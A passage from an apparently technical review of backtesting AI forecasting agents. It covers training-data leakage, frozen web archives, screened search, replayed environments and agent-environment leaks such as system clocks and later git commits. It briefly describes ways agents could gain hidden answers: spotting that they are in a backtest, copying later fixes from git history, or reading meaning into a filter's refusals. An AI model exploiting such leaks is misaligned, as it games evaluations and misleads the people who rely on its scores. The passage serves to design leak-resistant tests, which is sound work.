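| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
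| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

All five models did better on the older questions before the adjustment, but none had a significant positive gap after it. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, probably because GPT-5 was an imperfect match. The test can also detect only inflation that differs between the two periods. The stated cutoff for Qwen3.5-35B gives only the year, 2026, so its training data may have covered much of both periods, and equal inflation in each would cancel out.

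### The jump for GPT-5.5

ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they can't be affected by leakage. In another comparison, Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with the forecasts that its relatives GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had submitted at the time. This time, GPT-5.5's advantage did fall at its cutoff, by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

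They checked the jump in three ways. The difference between GPT-5.5 and its relatives showed little trend after the cutoff, and allowing for that trend reduced the jump only to 0.074. Some archived forecasts were made closer to the outcome than others, so they repeated the test with forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead and found a larger jump, of 0.108. They also tested dates where they expected no jump, and the largest change in either direction was 0.048.

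The evidence is good but not conclusive. Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it, and the repeated test had only 31 from before the cutoff. A test at 1 April 2026, four months after the cutoff, also gave a significant jump of 0.030. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier, they expected a jump of 0.042 but found −0.017, though only 18 questions resolved before that date.

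The comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 a jump of only 0.034. Both models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized the same outcomes from before December, so subtracting their scores could remove some of the leakage the comparison is meant to measure. The forecasts submitted at the time are a cleaner reference, which is a reason to give the 0.078 more weight.

The planted leaks showed that a jump can be about twice the true inflation and can include harm to forecasts after the cutoff. Subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's performance on every older question would therefore be wrong, so Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of leakage at the cutoff.

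### Leaks too small to detect

The tests on the other models could have missed inflation as large as the planted leaks caused. Those leaks inflated scores by 0.024 on average, while the smallest detectable effects in the two tables range from 0.046 to 0.111. With 64 documents per question, inflation was 0.063, still below the detectable size for four of the nine entries.

The smallest effect a test can detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.024, the most sensitive of these tests would need nearly four times as many independent questions, and the least sensitive about 21 times as many. The questions have to resolve fairly close to a particular model's cutoff, so a tester can't easily collect more.

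Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2%. They measured how often a model ranked a quarter with strong growth above one with weak growth, for which random guessing gives 0.5. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. But a model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, which it couldn't have known about. Associations with dates and eras can apparently help a model that has no memory of the outcome, so ordinary models should be compared with clean models, trained only on text from before the quarters tested, rather than with chance. Compared with a series of clean models, six of the seven ordinary ones showed significant memory.

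Arunkumar and colleagues then used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate current economic growth. The typical error was between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower with readings from models that had later information than with readings from the clean models. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. The later information appeared to increase the error in every case when 2021 was left out, but to reduce it in nearly every case when 2020 was left out. The models had retained some information about past growth, but these data can't show whether it improved the estimates.

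### The simulated-ignorance gap again

Recency also complicates the finding by Li and colleagues that models forecast older events better than newer ones even when told to ignore what they learned after 1 January 2023. When the models answered without written reasoning, the remaining gap was 0.064 or 0.086, depending on the type of model. The flagship models that failed Zhang and Stadie's check had gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 on questions whose outcomes they should not have known. These figures use different scores and periods, so they can't meaningfully be subtracted, but they are close enough that recency could account for a good part of the gap Li and colleagues found.

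The two sets of questions also differ in how far ahead a model has to forecast. The older questions had resolved by about April 2024, at most 16 months after the date in the instruction, while the newer ones resolved at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the newer questions because it would be forecasting further ahead. The human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, but they used the news available when each question opened. Their scores suggest that the two sets were about equally hard with current news, but don't show how well a model limited to information from 2022 could have forecast them.

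The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 is more persuasive because both models answered the same questions from late 2024, with GPT-5.1 in effect serving as the clean model. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.094 worse on questions from after both models' cutoffs than on the late-2024 questions, while GPT-5.1's was only 0.006 worse. The difference of 0.088 is an estimate of how much leakage inflated DeepSeek's score, assuming that the two models' scores would have changed equally without leakage.

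Li and colleagues argue that recency had no effect because both models were tested on the late-2024 questions at the same distance from the outcome. But the models' training cutoffs differ. If DeepSeek's training continued into the autumn, its data could have covered negotiations and opinion polls that GPT-5.1's did not, allowing it to forecast better without knowing any outcome. This possibility weakens the claim that the models were recalling outcomes. It is still consistent with the conclusion that the instruction to stop at January 2023 fails, because using that background would also violate the instruction.

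For recency to explain the whole difference, a few months of extra background would have to affect scores by more than the largest gap among the flagship models, whose questions mostly spanned longer periods. DeepSeek's fresher knowledge gave it no advantage on questions from after both cutoffs, although some of that knowledge may have been out of date by then. Some leakage of outcomes therefore seems likely, but a comparison of two models from different developers over one quarter can't establish how much.

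Li and colleagues also report that the average score worsened by about 0.13 at GPT-5.1's cutoff and by about 0.17 at the date they use for DeepSeek's. This is their best evidence against recency as the explanation, since a gradual loss of background shouldn't produce sudden changes at different dates for different models. But they averaged the scores by quarter, so a steep decline over three months would look the same as a sudden one. DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain by about three months.

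## Frozen archives and screened web search

Testers can't easily control what a model remembers, but they can choose what it reads. They need copies of web pages saved by the as-of date, because deleting leaks from today's search results doesn't restore the pages as people read them at the time. Some testers save pages themselves while a question is still open. Others search archives built for other purposes, or add live web pages that a language model has screened.

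### Collecting pages while a question is open

FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting agents, uses research agents to gather everything they can find on the web about each question, typically 10,000 to 20,000 addresses, and stores the text in its own archive. After the event, a forecasting agent researches the question in the stored pages, without internet access.

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first question set built this way. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, BTF-2. It contains 1,417 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had models write in autumn 2025. Each question has at least 6,000 stored pages, and the average is about 10,100. Many pages are stored for several questions, so the 16.2 million stored documents contain about 8.7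 million different pages.

The crawler saved the pages before the outcomes existed, so the agent can't see later edits, and this guarantee doesn't depend on a filter working correctly. But the real as-of date is then the date of the crawl. For example, one BTF-2 question asked whether Nigerian university lecturers would begin a new national strike between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, cited news from as late as 21 October and put the chance of a new strike at 72%. On 22 October, the union suspended the strike already under way, and no new one followed.

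The main drawback is that the tester has to crawl the web before the events happen. Each set also becomes outdated as newer models are trained on later data. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when it answered BTF-2 questions. FutureSearch has also published those questions with their outcomes, so later models may train on the answers.

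The current edition, BTF-3, has as-of dates in late April and May 2026. It had 1,907 questions when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described it, and has since grown to 2,386. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, so FutureSearch checked whether it had learned any outcomes in training. The model got all five forced-choice questions about events in May wrong, but five questions are too few to settle much. Its lead over other models is more informative. If it had learned outcomes, that lead should have been largest on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, but it was smaller there than on questions that resolved six weeks later. FutureSearch accepts that fresher background knowledge may still have helped Opus 5 search better.

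### Live ranking over saved pages

BTF agents search the saved pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google. RetroSearch sends each query to Serper, a service that returns live Google results, and removes every result without a saved copy. A simple language model then writes new snippets from the saved text, and the agent receives the remaining results in Google's usual format. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the server also enforces a separate cutoff for each question, whatever the agent requests.

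The agent therefore reads only old text, but today's Google search determines which old pages it finds and in what order. In the "wuhan" search, those results hinted at later events. Wang and colleagues report that the developers acknowledge this possible leak, and add that the same query can return different results in different runs.

Live ranking can also hide evidence. If a page has dropped out of Google's index, a search can't find it even though the database still holds a copy. After a major event, new articles may fill the top of Google's results. RetroSearch removes them, which could leave the agent with little to read on the questions where such an event occurred.

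A rough comparison in BTF-2 suggests that the ranking probably leaks little about the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues gave models summaries of research done on the live web in autumn 2025, when the ranking could not yet reflect the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.153 with these summaries and 0.131 when it searched the saved pages itself (lower is better). Hindsight in the ranking could explain some of that gain, but so could the freedom to choose its own searches. A strong hint in the ranking should have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro too, but it scored 0.141 with the summaries and 0.143 with its own searches.

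### Reddit as an archive

Ye and colleagues' test, Hindcast, replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using a fixed copy of posts and comments from 20 Reddit communities instead of live search. The copy covers January 2024 to January 2026 and holds about 18.3 million documents, nearly all of them comments.

Each document has an exact creation time. Every tool the agent uses, whether it searches for posts, opens a comment thread or looks up an author's history, goes through a database rule that checks each row and returns only documents created before the as-of date. The search tool also skips whole months that begin after that date. Within the month that contains the as-of date, only the row check excludes later posts.

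The search uses an encoder from 2025 to rank posts by how closely their meaning matches the query. Most questions have an as-of date of 31 January 2026, so the encoder's training data can contain little information about later events.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Each model answered 216 forecasting questions from memory alone and then with access to the archive. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long chains of reasoning crowded out the evidence. Two of the eight that improved still did worse than a constant 50% forecast.

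### Markets kept for their evidence

The way Ye and colleagues chose the 216 questions makes these gains hard to interpret. They started with 3,427 markets that had resolved to "yes" or "no". For each one, a language model searched the archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the answer that turned out to be right. Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong support, then balanced the "yes" and "no" answers and spread the questions across topics.

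They reasonably wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed, but the rule also removes markets that Reddit users discussed at length and got wrong. Suppose Reddit users favour the eventual outcome on 70 markets out of 100 and the other side on 30. A forecaster who always gives their favourite an 80% chance scores 0.04 on the first group and 0.64 on the second. The average is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the tester keeps only the 70 markets that Reddit users got right, the same forecaster scores 0.04, and reading Reddit appears to improve the score by seven times as much.

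The selection also rewards gullible forecasters. A forecaster who assigns a 95% probability to whichever outcome Reddit favours would score 0.27 across all 100 markets, worse than the constant forecast, but almost zero on the selected 70. Wang and colleagues make the same basic objection, that the set favours questions its archive already answers. The *PROPHET* dataset has a similar rule, but the rule removed few questions.

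The real effect is much weaker than in this example, because agents often failed to find the supporting posts. When Qwen3-8B ran its own searches, it rated the evidence as strong on about 65 of the 216 markets and as nonexistent on another 65. Retrieval made forecasts worse on some topics. Most entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always "no". The agents found posts from excited fans and raised their forecasts. Across eight models, retrieval changed entertainment answers from correct to wrong 31 more times than from wrong to correct.

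That result is more persuasive than the overall improvement because it appeared even though the test favoured reading Reddit. Establishing that retrieval helps eight of nine models would require markets chosen without regard to which side the posts supported.

### Votes and edits after the as-of date

Hindcast's archive excludes any post or comment with a voting score below 5, and any post with fewer than three comments. Ye and colleagues describe the monthly files as captured at posting time, but a post has no comments when it first appears. The counts must have been recorded later, and they don't say how much later.

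Votes cast after the as-of date could therefore decide which earlier posts the agent can read. Suppose two fans predict different winners on 30 January, and neither comment gets many votes. After the final, readers return to the correct prediction and raise its score to 5, while the wrong one stays at 2. The archive then contains only the correct prediction, correctly dated 30 January. The row check can't detect the problem because it tests only when the comment was written, not when people voted for it.

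Edits pose a similar risk. If the files record a post some time after it appeared, its author could have changed the text in between without changing the creation time. Ye and colleagues also drop posts whose text or author has been deleted, which could remove predictions that embarrassed their authors.

The effect is probably small. Most votes on a Reddit post come soon after it appears, so only posts from shortly before the as-of date are at much risk. Half the markets closed at least 23 days after their as-of date. Ye and colleagues also moved the as-of date to a quarter of the way through each market's life, when later votes would seldom reflect the outcome. The archive still improved Qwen3-8B's score by 0.040, compared with 0.044 when the date was at the end. A tester could remove the doubt by rebuilding the archive without the vote and comment rules.

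Ye and colleagues explain the gains on sports and awards partly by saying that an agent in the right thread "can read the answer back". That would be retrieval instead of forecasting, and it could happen if an event ended before its market formally closed. But in the same comparison, the gain was nearly as large with much earlier dates, so such cases can't explain most of it, at least for this model.

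### An archive combined with the live web

FABench, a test built by Wang and colleagues, combines an archive with screened web search. All 287 of its questions, including the one about UK growth, have an as-of date of 1 July 2026.

The archive has about 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, captured between September 2025 and the as-of date. It also has the last revision before that date of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. Because Common Crawl gathers news without reference to any particular question, a tester can choose the questions afterwards, which BTF doesn't allow. The Wikipedia articles are less independent of the questions, because Wang and colleagues selected them from the people and topics named in the questions and their sources. The selection could therefore reflect hindsight even though the text is old.

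The archive uses BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Wang and colleagues count words only in documents from before the as-of date. If they included later articles, a name that became famous in August would count as a common word, and the rankings for July would change. Keeping the archive and word counts fixed also gives the same results every time.

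A news archive lacks many company, regulator and industry pages, so the tool also searches the live web. Each web page goes through these steps:

1. The tool asks Google for pages dated before 1 July and fetches their current text.
2. It blocks 14 prediction-market sites and replaces Wikipedia articles with their last earlier revisions.
3. A reviewing model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the as-of date and the page, but neither the question nor the answer. It removes menus, recommendation lists and live widgets that could contain newer headlines.
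4. The reviewer judges whether the remaining text was public by the as-of date. If it can't tell, it can run two searches and read three pages, none of which the agent receives.
5. If the text contains later information or its timing remains unclear, the tool withholds the whole page. Otherwise the agent receives the cleaned text, and the search result shows sentences copied from it instead of Google's snippet.

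Wang and colleagues withhold whole pages because the text around a deleted passage might still hint at what it said. This also removes some legitimate evidence. If one sentence was added to an article in August, the agent can't see even the text that was available in June.

When the agent asks for ten results, it gets the archive's top five documents and up to five web pages. The tool doesn't replace withheld pages, and in a sample of 700 forecasts, about a third of the web page slots stayed empty. If the agent tries to open a withheld page directly, it gets the same error message as for a broken link, so the error doesn't reveal that the page contained later news.

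The web half still has some of RetroSearch's weakness, because the reviewer considers only pages that today's Google returns. The empty places in the results might also give a faint clue to what happened later. For example, a search about a merger could have more of them if the merger went ahead and many sites updated their pages.

### What the reviewer misses

In the runs that used only screened web search, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. To check how reliable these decisions were, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages retrieved for 100 questions, once at the low reasoning effort used in the test runs and once at high effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of pages. The model passed 14 pages (about 0.5%) at low effort that it flagged at high effort as disclosing later information.

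Fourteen pages could affect at most 14 of the 100 questions, and some of the pages probably contained nothing useful about the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues audited ordinary date filters and found that 41% of questions had at least one page on Google that revealed the answer. The screening therefore seems to remove most of the risk of leakage, although the two audits define a leak differently.

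The true number of misses could be higher, because nobody checked these pages and a model may make the same mistake twice. Wang and colleagues estimate that the reviewer's training ended in early 2026, so the reviewer would not recognise an undated remark about an event in August as later news unless the wording made that clear or a search found the date.

### Scores with each source

Wang and colleagues report scores on the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score $B$ into

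$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B}).$$

Higher is better on this scale. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. Each agent answered the questions with no search, with each source alone, and with both:

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
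| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The archive column is the most useful for judging leakage because every document in the archive existed by the as-of date. The archive alone still provided about four-fifths of the average gain from using both sources. El Lahib and colleagues had found that clean pages made practically no difference to forecasts, which raised the possibility that search only seems to help because of leaks. FABench is good evidence that search can help without leaks.

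How much the archive helps varies with the questions. Wang and colleagues also ran an earlier version of the environment on 232 questions with an as-of date of 1 March. In that run, the archive lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 54.1 to 52.6 and changed the scores of two smaller models by half a point or less. The earlier version allowed only 20 tool calls per question instead of 100, which may explain the difference.

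All eight models scored higher with screened web search than with the archive. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, the average lead was 0.92 points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.77. Wang and colleagues argue that leaks can account for at most this lead, because the archive contains none. This limit depends on the legitimate pages on the web being at least as useful as those in the archive. If they were less useful, leaks could raise scores by more than the measured lead, because part of the gain would be offset by the less useful pages.

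The web's advantage was largest on questions about technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions often depend on company or regulator pages, which a news archive may not contain. That's plausible, but the owners of such pages also tend to update them when a product ships or a drug is approved, so either better coverage or a small leak could explain the pattern.

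Some forecasts suggest that the screening worked. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. In every setting, the models gave this a chance of at least 72%, in line with industry predictions. The film took $43.1 million, and a single later box-office report would have given an agent the correct answer.

### A filter that knows the answer

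The Agentic Time Machine also screens the live web, but its filter receives the question and the correct answer. The filter removes anything that carries a date after the as-of date, and anything that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date. One model checks search results and a stronger one checks the pages the agent opens.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* tests five agents on 61 past questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark. Turning the filter on lowered their scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. One question asked for the highest price Apple shares would reach on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, an agent gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With it, the agent's answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

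To measure the filter's mistakes, the developers labelled 150 search tool outputs and 150 page visits without looking at its decisions. The filter missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search results and none of 41 in the pages, though with so small a sample, the true miss rate for pages could still be around 7%. In a test about the American box office chart for March 2026, one missed search result revealed that *Hoppers* had topped the chart in the middle of that month. The page was falsely dated 2019, and the filter let it through even though it had the answer.

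Of the 55 pages the filter blocked in the sample, 14 were safe. The drop of 25 to 37 points therefore reflects the loss of some legitimate evidence as well as the removal of leaks.

These losses are worse than random ones because they depend on the outcome. The award-nomination forecast that the filter withheld was *Variety*'s correct prediction that the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Suppose ten critics had published predictions, seven saying "yes" and three saying "no". A filter that consistently removed correct predictions would leave the agent with only the three critics who said "no". An honest forecast might then fall from 70% to 20%, which would raise the Brier score on that question from 0.09 to 0.64. If the film had not been nominated, the same filter would have removed the three correct predictions and left the seven wrong ones.

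The developers argue that if the filter blocks too much, the agent only has to run extra searches. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in other publications and ended up with much the same information. But it could do so only because the filter was inconsistent, and a better filter following the same rule would have blocked those predictions too.

The tilt can also inflate scores. If the surviving evidence tends to be wrong, a system can score well by betting against it. Picking the best of many versions in this environment could favor that habit, which would fail in live use. The agent can also learn from the filter's refusals, because opening a blocked page returns a message that access is restricted. If the page is an old article with the headline "Why *Bugonia* will be nominated", the agent can infer that the headline was probably right. Nobody has shown that agents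 exploit either weakness, but withholding the answer from the reviewer rules out both.

The two systems also differ on pages whose timing is unclear. The Agentic Time Machine lets them through, and in one test an agent copied a closing value for Japan's Nikkei share index from an undated LinkedIn post. The value came from a different day, so the answer was wrong. FABench would have withheld the post. Its rule removes more legitimate pages, but the answer to the question doesn't affect which pages it removes.

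### Evidence the archive lacks

An archive with no text from after the test date can still misrepresent the past by leaving out what people could have read at the time. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard BTF-2 questions. On 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts leaned the wrong way. Liptay and colleagues say they can't tell whether the archive lacked the decisive information, the agent reasoned badly, or something unlikely happened.

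Running a second agent on the same question can sometimes show whether a poor forecast came from missing evidence or poor searching. Opus 4.6 gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would approve a recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. None of its 17 searches included COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host. A stronger system using the same archive recognised the summit as a reason to pass the bill quickly and gave it 70%. The bill passed in October. Opus 4.6 had missed evidence that was in the archive because it didn't search for it.

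Gaps in a news archive are easier to see when results are split by topic. In FABench, the archive alone raised the average score on health questions by 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for screened web search. On culture questions, the gains were 1.7 and 6.0. On finance questions, which newspapers cover closely, the archive did slightly better than web search. Unless leaks explain the web's advantage, a tester who used only the archive would greatly underestimate how well agents forecast drug approvals in practice.

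Screened web search also has gaps, because screening can't restore pages that are no longer available. In tests of the Agentic Time Machine with its filter turned off, most agents still scored only 60 to 69 out of 100. One reason was that websites had deleted relevant pages or put them behind paywalls, and search engines had stopped listing others. Someone searching on the reconstructed date could have read some of those pages.

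Missing evidence probably lowers scores most for agents that read many pages. In FABench, the number of pages an agent read was closely related to how much it gained from search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read about nine pages per question, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one and so would benefit little from a richer archive. An archive with large gaps could therefore change the ranking as well as lower the scores.

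The web's average lead over the archive in FABench is equivalent to about 0.008 in Brier score. On BTF-2, FutureSearch's best system beat the best single agent by only 0.011. If missing evidence affects two systems differently, it could account for much of a gap that size.

Missing evidence can improve a score. One FABench question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. With only the news archive, every model gave this a chance of 40% or less. With only screened web search, four models gave it between 50% and 75%, and two of them cited a rumoured launch window from social media. The launch didn't happen. The rumour was missing from the archive, so it couldn't mislead the models there, but a real forecaster in July might well have believed it.

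The easiest way to judge how much an archive loses overall is to compare it with the live web. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web. However, their 89 tasks were research problems that people had already solved, whereas a forecast may depend on a minor page that nobody thought to save.

Missing evidence also matters when testers compare agents with people. On the 54 FABench questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight agents with both sources scored between 1.8 points below the market price and 2.7 points above it. The traders could read foreign-language news, paywalled reports and pages that have since disappeared. An agent that matched them with less to read may forecast better than its score indicates, if the reviewer let no later facts through on those questions.

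## Replayed agent environments and their agreement with live runs

An archive controls which documents an agent can read, but the agent also works on a computer with a clock, files, installed programs and perhaps a network connection. Any of these can leak information from after the reconstructed date, however good the archive is.

### What a computer gives away

Suppose a tester runs an agent as if it were 1 August 2022, but the agent checks the computer's clock and sees December 2026. The agent now knows that it is in a backtest and can work out which answers somebody could have confirmed by now, even though it has learned nothing about any event. File dates and program version numbers give the same hint.

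Some software also contains facts from after the simulated date. A current package of British public holidays would list 19 September 2022, the day of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral. If an agent in a test set in August 2022 loaded the package to count working days, it would find a holiday that nobody had announced yet, which would make a question about the Queen's health very easy to answer.

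A tester can set the clock back, install older programs and disconnect the network. Disconnecting also cuts off the news, so the tester has to supply it some other way.

### Three months of news, one day at a time

FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues released in May 2026, gives the agent news one day at a time. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 and runs for 88 days. On the first day the agent has about 7.12 million articles from 141 news sources, going back to January 2023, and about 244,000 more arrive during the simulation. The articles come from Common Crawl's news collection, which keeps dated copies that later edits don't change.

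The agent keeps its usual tools for running commands and reading and writing files, but it can read only its own workspace and the article folders up to the simulated date. Goel and colleagues disabled web search and commands such as curl, which fetches pages from the internet. A search tool finds passages in the permitted articles by keyword and meaning.

All 330 questions are open from the start and resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. The only actions the environment requires are submitting a forecast and moving on to the next day. After a question's resolution date, the environment adds the correct answer to the agent's question file. This lets the agent learn from its mistakes, and it isn't a leak because a live forecaster would also know the answer by then.

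Accurate resolution dates matter more with the daily schedule than in a test with one as-of date, because agents can revise a forecast until the day before the question resolves. If newspapers reported an outcome two days before the listed date, the agent could read it. Goel and colleagues say they made these dates more reliable when they built the question set.

### Scoring several guesses

The questions have short free-form answers, such as a name, and the agent can spread its probability over up to five of them. The score for a question is

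$$1-\sum_o (p_o-y_o)^2,$$

where $p_o$ is the probability the agent gave to answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't list it. Higher is better: certainty in the right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and certainty in a wrong answer scores −1.

Suppose an agent names one answer with probability $p$, and the answer really has probability $q$ of being right. Its expected score is

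$$q\,[1-(1-p)^2]-(1-q)\,p^2 = p\,(2q-p).$$

This is positive unless $p$ is more than twice $q$. If an answer has a 20% chance of being correct, an agent that gives it 20% should gain a little, while one that gives it 50% should lose. A negative average is therefore a sign of serious overconfidence, because even an agent that knows very little can avoid it by giving low probabilities.

Most of the agents failed in this way. Only GPT 5.5 started with a positive score, and the open-weight models still had negative scores at the end when they ran in the software recommended for them. They did better in software that Goel and colleagues designed to guide the agent's forecasting and help it keep notes. The team developed it on questions from May to August 2025, so it wasn't tuned to the test period.

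GPT 5.5 was also the most accurate, but it was often too confident. In 27.4% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the first-day forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. None of them brought its score back up to zero by the end, although the environment showed them that their forecasts were scoring badly.

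### What the new articles added

Goel and colleagues also varied when GPT 5.5 forecast and what it could read:

| Setting | Share of top answers correct |
|---|---|
| Normal simulation, but no new articles arrive | 17.9% |
| Normal simulation | 24.8% |
| Each question asked separately, one day before it resolves | 31.2% |

The new articles clearly helped. Asking about each question separately helped more, probably because the agent could concentrate on one question and had no earlier forecast to defend. When questions were asked separately, an agent that ran its own searches was right about twice as often as one that was given the results of one search for the question's title.

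These figures are also decent evidence against widespread leakage. An agent that had found a file of outcomes would probably have answered far more than a third of the questions correctly, but a leak on a handful of questions would be much harder to notice.

Some FutureSim questions had matching contracts on Polymarket. GPT 5.5's forecasts moved ahead of the market on the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential run-off, but were much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal's next prime minister, the agent followed the market with a slight delay, which Goel and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of social media posts in the archive. An agent that beats the market in a replay may be forecasting well, but a leak would produce the same pattern. These cases therefore deserve a closer check than the agent's failures.

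FutureSim works because a forecast doesn't change what happens next. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a replay is much less suitable for agents whose actions have consequences. If a trading agent had really bought a million dollars' worth of contracts in January, the price would have moved and other traders would have reacted, but the recorded prices don't include those effects.

### Old code with its later fixes

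Many tests of coding agents also reconstruct the past, although people seldom call them backtests. The tester takes a bug that developers have since fixed, gives the agent the code from before the fix, and checks whether the agent's repair works. The as-of date is just before the developers' fix.

Developers usually manage code with Git, which records each saved set of changes as a commit. Setting a project back to an earlier commit changes the files in the working folder but doesn't erase the later commits. If the tester copied the project after the bug was fixed, the copy's history still contains the fix. An agent can list that history with a routine command, find a commit whose description matches the bug, and copy the repair. The agent may do this without trying to cheat, because reading a project's history is a normal way to find out why the code looks as it does.

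Disconnecting the network doesn't help, since the answer is already on the disk. Removing the labels that point to later commits may not be enough either, because Git can keep unlabelled commits for some time. Building a fresh repository with only the chosen commit and the ones that led to it is safer. Filtering by commit date is less reliable, because the date comes from the developer's computer and a change written in March may not have been added to the public project until June.

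Software packages pose a similar problem. Most projects depend on packages written by other people, and an installer normally fetches the newest compatible version. An agent that is supposed to be working in March 2025 could therefore install a 2026 version that already fixes the bug or has release notes describing the fix.

The remedy is to allow only package versions uploaded on or before the as-of date. Upload dates are more reliable than the dates on web pages because the package registry records them itself. Python's main registry also doesn't let authors replace an uploaded file with another of the same name. But authors can delete old versions, so a project that ran on the as-of date may no longer install.

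### Forecasting live, then again in a replay

A tester can inspect the clock, files and network at length and still overlook something. Another way to check the reconstruction is to run agents live, save their forecasts, and later run the same agents in a replay of the same moment. If the reconstruction is good, the live and replayed forecasts should be about as similar as forecasts from two live runs.

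Epochal, which three co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI started, reported a test of this kind when it launched on 24 November 2026. Its product, Time Portal, lets agents search and read the web as it was at a chosen moment. According to TradingCenter, an Italian financial site, the company says it has indexed more than a trillion pages from 30 years of the web. Time Portal also provides an isolated computer whose clock, software and network access match the chosen date.

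Clubic's *3 cofondateurs de xAI conçoivent une IA capable de prédire les événements* (2026) explains that part of the purpose is to keep the agent from noticing that it is in the past. 24.kg's *Новая компания Epochal научит искусственный интеллект предсказывать будущее* adds that Epochal matches the computer to the period in which the model was trained. This makes sense because a model that learned about the software of 2025 may treat a computer from 2015 as suspicious, whatever date its clock shows.

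For the test, agents forecast 347 questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket while the outcomes were unknown. Some weeks later, Epochal repeated the experiment under three conditions and measured how closely the errors matched those of the live forecasts. TradingCenter gives these figures from the company:

| Condition of the later run | Correlation with the live errors |
|---|---|
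| Time Portal, set to the moment of the live forecast | 0.98 |
| No web access | 0.49 |
| Today's web, after the outcomes were known | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation. The agents with today's web could look up the answers, so their remaining errors had little to do with what had been hard to forecast. The agents without web access did poorly on some of the same questions as the live agents, presumably because some outcomes surprise everyone. It is therefore more useful to compare Time Portal's 0.98 with their 0.49 than with zero.

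The comparison can't reveal leakage through the model's memory, because the model was trained before the outcomes existed. If a tester uses Time Portal to put the same model in 2019, its training data will still include what happened in 2020. The pages may also be less faithful for older dates, and nobody can check those dates against live runs, because today's agents made no forecasts in 2019. Clubic notes that Epochal has not explained how it gathered its pages.

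### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.98 means that the results of the two runs closely followed a linear relationship, not that the agents were right 98% of the time or that the errors were equally large in both runs. TradingCenter gives the example of the series 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6, which correlate perfectly although every number differs.

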